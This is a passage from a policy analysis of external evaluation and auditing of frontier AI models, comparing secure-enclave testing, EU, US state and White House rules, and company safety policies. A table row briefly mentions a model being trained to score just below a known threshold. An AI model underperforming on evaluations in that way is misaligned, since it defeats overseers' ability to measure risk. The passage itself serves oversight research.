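The risks of giving evaluators access are better considered separately, because each needs a different remedy. Protected hardware should make it much harder to steal weights, but it does little about an evaluator who discovers and remembers a way around the safeguards. Hurel and colleagues therefore combine technical controls with procedures and contracts, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date. Their framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers, but not government regulators.

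### Which needs for secrecy the tools remove

These tools mainly protect the tester and the developer from each other. They do much less to stop either or both from withholding information from the public.

| Reason for secrecy | What the tools change |
|---|---|
| The developer might train on the questions | Mostly solved, if the enclave is sound and the developer doesn't control its verification |
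| The evaluator might copy the weights | Mostly solved for black-box tests |
| The evaluator might learn trade secrets from the model's internal activity | Possibly reduced, but the interface is untested |
| The test material would help criminals or reveal weapon designs | No change, because it still can't be public |
| A developer might train a model to score just below a known threshold | No change, though a fingerprint can prove that the threshold stayed the same |
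| The result would embarrass the developer or the government | No change |

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most in computer security and government testing. Both would be harder than the pilot, which used a small model on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and a hacking test also needs target computers, which would have to be inside the protected environment or connect to it safely. An intelligence agency might also refuse to put classified questions on a cloud whose owner verifies the attestation.

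Where the method works, it weakens a common argument for withholding results. A published score and a general description of the test need not reveal the model's weights or the test questions, so developers have less reason to say that openness would expose their model, and testers have less reason to say that it would spoil the questions.

The two sides could go further and agree before the test that the enclave will sign the score and send it straight to a public website. Neither could then suppress a result after seeing it. The test would have to be graded automatically, unlike AVERI's, and publication would have to be delayed if the score might point attackers to an unfixed flaw. Whoever launched the enclave could still switch it off during the test, and a developer that expected a bad score could refuse to take part.

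## What laws, company policies and audit standards accept as adequate

A developer that expects a bad score can refuse an outside test unless a rule requires it to accept one. By the autumn of 2026, a European code, three American state laws, a White House accord and the companies' own safety policies covered outside review. Most of these seem to have been written with private evaluators in mind, so deciding whether a secret government test would satisfy them takes some interpretation.

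### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they do this by signing the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). The code's safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

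For each risk, signatories must evaluate the model themselves and also have qualified outsiders evaluate it, with two exceptions. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

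The exception for similar models saves companies from paying for the same test after every small update. But the developer decides whether the models are similar, and an outside evaluator might have disagreed. The exception for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and don't find one could also matter, because few organisations have the necessary skills.

To qualify under the code, evaluators must meet criteria for expertise, information security and willingness to protect trade secrets. Developers that sign the code must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries without permission. They send any available evaluation reports to the EU's AI Office with their own report on the model, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove sensitive commercial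 information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The code therefore allows a good deal of secrecy towards the public. But if American officials ran a classified test and didn't give the developer the results, the developer couldn't use them in its risk assessment or pass them to the AI Office. The NSA's benchmark would also cover only one of the four risks. A test by a government institute that shares its findings with the developer, as UK AISI does, would fit the code much better.

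### California and New York ask for disclosure

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also apply to the largest developers. Neither requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (July 2026). SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

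SB 53 requires developers to report outside evaluators' involvement, but it doesn't say how independent those evaluators must be or what they must see. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes the redactions in general terms. It could therefore probably meet the reporting requirement by stating that a federal agency had tested the model, and it could withhold the classified details. A truthful statement that nobody outside the company had tested the model would also meet the requirement.

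### Illinois requires an annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Act's most significant departure from the laws in California and New York.

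The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must also have worked with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act does not limit how much an auditor can earn from one client, although it requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which may limit it.

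Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects secrets but would make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding, or for a second auditor to repeat the work. The audit provisions do not cover whether the auditor can run tests on a model.

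Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can redact for much the same reasons as in California, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The Act doesn't give the auditor a right to contest redactions in public, which METR can do at Anthropic. State officials who ask for the report also receive a redacted version. But another clause exempts unredacted copies that officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

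### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The Act requires developers to define thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set any.

Suppose a developer's framework adopts the invented virology test and promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 60 per cent. Its model scores 57 per cent, and the developer sells it without them. The auditor could correctly report that the developer had followed its framework, even though the answer key was wrong on eight questions and the model should have scored 61. A good auditor might notice the mistake, but the Act doesn't require auditors to check the science.

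The audit must include a detailed assessment of internal controls and explain any material deviation from the rules. It would therefore be better at catching a developer that had skipped the test, or whose managers had ignored a score of 65, than at finding errors in the developer's tests.

Employees may report problems that the auditor misses. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting system and give monthly updates to the employee who made a report. An employee who knows that managers withheld a file from the auditor could report it through this system.

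### Whether Illinois would accept a classified test

A classified test of what a model can do, like the NSA's, couldn't replace the Illinois audit, because the audit examines how the company behaves and the NSA doesn't produce a signed report for publication.

The Act lets the state's emergency management agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with the Act. To qualify, the federal document must require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, or stricter, and include comparable rules for reporting serious incidents. Executive Order 14409 requires neither, and participation is voluntary, so it wouldn't qualify.

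The Illinois agency would face a harder decision if the federal government later required audits by security-cleared assessors. Those assessors might see more than a private auditor and depend less on the developer. But if their reports were secret, the public would lose the document that Illinois requires developers to publish. The Act doesn't specify how to weigh better access against less publication.

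Illinois also relies on confidential reporting. Every three months by default, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. So although the public will learn whether a developer followed its rules, only officials will hear about some of the models that outsiders can't test.

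Another provision bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that advertised a secret government test while knowing its model had done badly might break this rule, but someone would have to find out the result before the rule could be enforced.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

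1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and tries to ensure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

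The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and neither article mentions any duty to publish them.

Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or exclude a major risk from the assessment, and customers could mistake the result for a broad endorsement. Desai's objection is sound, although she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably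 gain business from stricter qualifications.

Evaluators described as "independent" can have different financial ties to the company they evaluate, as Anthropic's do. METR takes no fee. Anthropic has also appointed Accenture, a large consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for this work directly until it can arrange government or pooled funding. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

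Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but the team doing the work might depend on them. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Both METR and Accenture could satisfy the accord.

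The NSA's benchmark fits the accord poorly, because the outside evaluator is supposed to check the company's controls, whereas the benchmark measures hacking ability. A secret government attempt to get past a model's safeguards would fit better. The accord is so loosely worded that a company could probably claim credit for either, and nobody has the authority to reject the claim.

### When Anthropic's policy makes outside review compulsory

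Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is much more specific than the accord. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must get an external review of any report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. The company's models cross it if they can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and is likely to accelerate further.

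A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that readers of the public version would need to meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, its board, the officer responsible for the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make this finding. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

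The rule makes some sense, since a reviewer with the full report can check the argument for readers who can't. But it doesn't cover some dangerous cases. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research, Anthropic could redact most of the biology chapter and the policy still wouldn't automatically require an outside review.

Anthropic also writes, revises and applies the definition of "highly capable". Under the July version, steady overall progress doesn't cross the threshold for faster progress, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. METR later found that scores on Anthropic's main capability index were rising nearly twice as fast as before. A small change in the definition could therefore determine whether outside review is compulsory, although the index isn't the same as the policy's measure of progress.

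The Long-Term Benefit Trust can close some of these gaps. Since April 2026, it has been able to request a public or private external review of a whole risk report or particular sections (Anthropic, 2026). In the biology example, the Trust could request a review even though the automatic rule didn't apply.

Anthropic has invited METR to review reports when its policy didn't require it to. It can stop without breaking the policy, unless the Trust intervenes.

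### What the policy gives reviewers

Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, but the Trust has to approve them. Under the policy, the Trust can reject a weak reviewer but can't appoint one that Anthropic hasn't proposed. Reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and with the ways tests can mislead. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. The policy also advises against teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

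At least one outside reviewer must see each section of the report, with only the redactions needed to obey the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. But Anthropic can give different sections to different reviewers. One might read the section on security and another the section on a model's hidden goals, so neither might notice if the two sections made incompatible assumptions.

The policy entitles reviewers to the report but not to the model or the raw evidence, and Anthropic only expects to spend "some time" answering follow-up questions. These limits could matter, because a follow-up question from METR in 2025 revealed that Anthropic had given a mistaken answer.

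The external review can also arrive after Anthropic has decided what to do with the model. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve the report and make that decision, then send the report to the board and the Trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic wants to complete external reviews before the board and Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

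Reviewers must keep confidential information secret, but otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR did not have that freedom in its reviews that spring, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Reviewers must also say whether the redactions were justified and whether any redacted material was important to their disagreements.

A classified test wouldn't count as an external review under this policy, because the reviewer has to assess Anthropic's report and comment publicly. If Anthropic cited NNSA tests as the main evidence that its nuclear safeguards were adequate, the law might also forbid it to show the results to an uncleared reviewer, who would then have to assess the argument without them. The Trust could request a private review by someone with a clearance, but the public would still have to rely on that person's word.

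At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the fully unredacted report, so they can check what the public can't. Before July, Anthropic promised in the policy to give that report to all staff with regular clearance. Employees can also report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like the Illinois audit, this review focuses on compliance and doesn't assess whether the company's judgements about risk were right.

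### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the company more discretion over outside scrutiny. OpenAI arranges outside tests of dangerous capabilities if it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testing is available. It applies a similar condition to tests in which outsiders attack its safeguards. Its internal safety advisory group can also consult independent experts.

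The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise doesn't automatically require a published external review at any point. Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety. Officials would receive this warning privately, after the company had made its own assessment, so outsiders would have little chance to correct that assessment.

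A classified test would satisfy these versions more easily than Anthropic's policy, because they don't require outsiders to publish anything. In practice, both companies have let outsiders do more than these documents require. OpenAI's agreements with METR and Apollo, for example, include rights to publish. But those rights come from contracts, which can expire and can differ between evaluators.

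### What an audit report should disclose

Most of these rules specify little about what an evaluation report should contain. Staufer and colleagues proposed a standard form, the audit card, with six kinds of information: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. The card makes evaluations easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether an evaluation is good.

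Existing reports left out most of the details that belong under integrity, and the paper found that most regulations and safety frameworks gave little guidance on reporting them.

Illinois will require many of the disclosures on an audit card. Auditors will have to name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest, and explain their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed. None of this would reveal a test question or a trade secret. Government testers could also fill in most of an audit card. For example, UK AISI could say how long it had access to a model and whether the safeguards were off without publishing its test questions.

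Professional audit standards can make audits more consistent, but they don't define what counts as safe. Desai welcomes a new combination of SOC 2 examinations, an established audit of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Regular retesting helps when a company keeps changing its product. But a customer who doesn't know which risks the tests left out could still be falsely reassured by a certificate.

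### Six questions for any evaluation

No law or standard contains the following list. It is a synthesis of the rules above, the court cases on secret evidence and the record of confidential reviews:

1. Who chose the reviewer?
2. What did the reviewer see?
3. Who argued the other side?
4. Who could block publication?
5. What did the public receive?
6. What follows from failure?

The questions about choice and access overlap with the rules on independence. The question about the other side comes from the courts, and none of the laws or policies above provides for it. The last question is included because an excellent test can still have no effect on the developer. The table applies the questions to four cases.

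| Question | US classified process | UK AISI evaluation | METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report | Double-blind pilot (AVERI's part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | The president, by executive order; developers choose whether to take part | The government; developers choose whether to give access | Anthropic | Google and its partners, by agreement |
| What did the reviewer see? | A covered model for up to 30 days; the depth of access is not public | Varies; sometimes unreleased models, but less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The redacted passages, a draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions | The model's answers to AVERI's prompts, but not its weights |
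| Who argued the other side? | Nobody with that task | Nobody with that task, though outside advisers review test plans | Nobody with that task, though METR challenged Anthropic's reasoning | Nobody |
| Who could block publication? | Government officials | Unclear, because the terms of access are rarely public | Anthropic, which had a general veto | Not public; AVERI gave Google a confidential report |
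| What did the public receive? | No official results | Some results, and some faults listed in developers' reports | Two versions of the review, with METR's disagreements | A description of the method, but no safety score |
| What follows from failure? | Nothing automatic; officials can use other laws or informal pressure | Nothing automatic; the developer may fix the fault | Nothing automatic; Anthropic revised its report | Nothing; the pilot was testing the method |

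Scoring these answers and adding up the points would be a mistake. The public learned far more from METR than from the NSA, even though no developer had chosen the NSA and METR looks worst on the question about blocking publication. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review but didn't.

Improving the answer to one question may also leave the answers to the others unchanged. An earlier draft of the executive order would have given the government 90 days with a model instead of 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump delayed signing that draft after the industry objected. Ninety days would have let the NSA test more thoroughly, especially against targets that take a model more than a day to break into. But the public would still not have received the results, and the developer would still have had no duty to act on them.

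In the Illinois audit, the developer will choose the auditor, and no one will be assigned to argue the other side. But the developer will be able to redact the report, not suppress it, and any material breach the auditor describes will reach the attorney general. These provisions deal with publication and failure better than those in any of the four cases, although the audit may never include testing a model.
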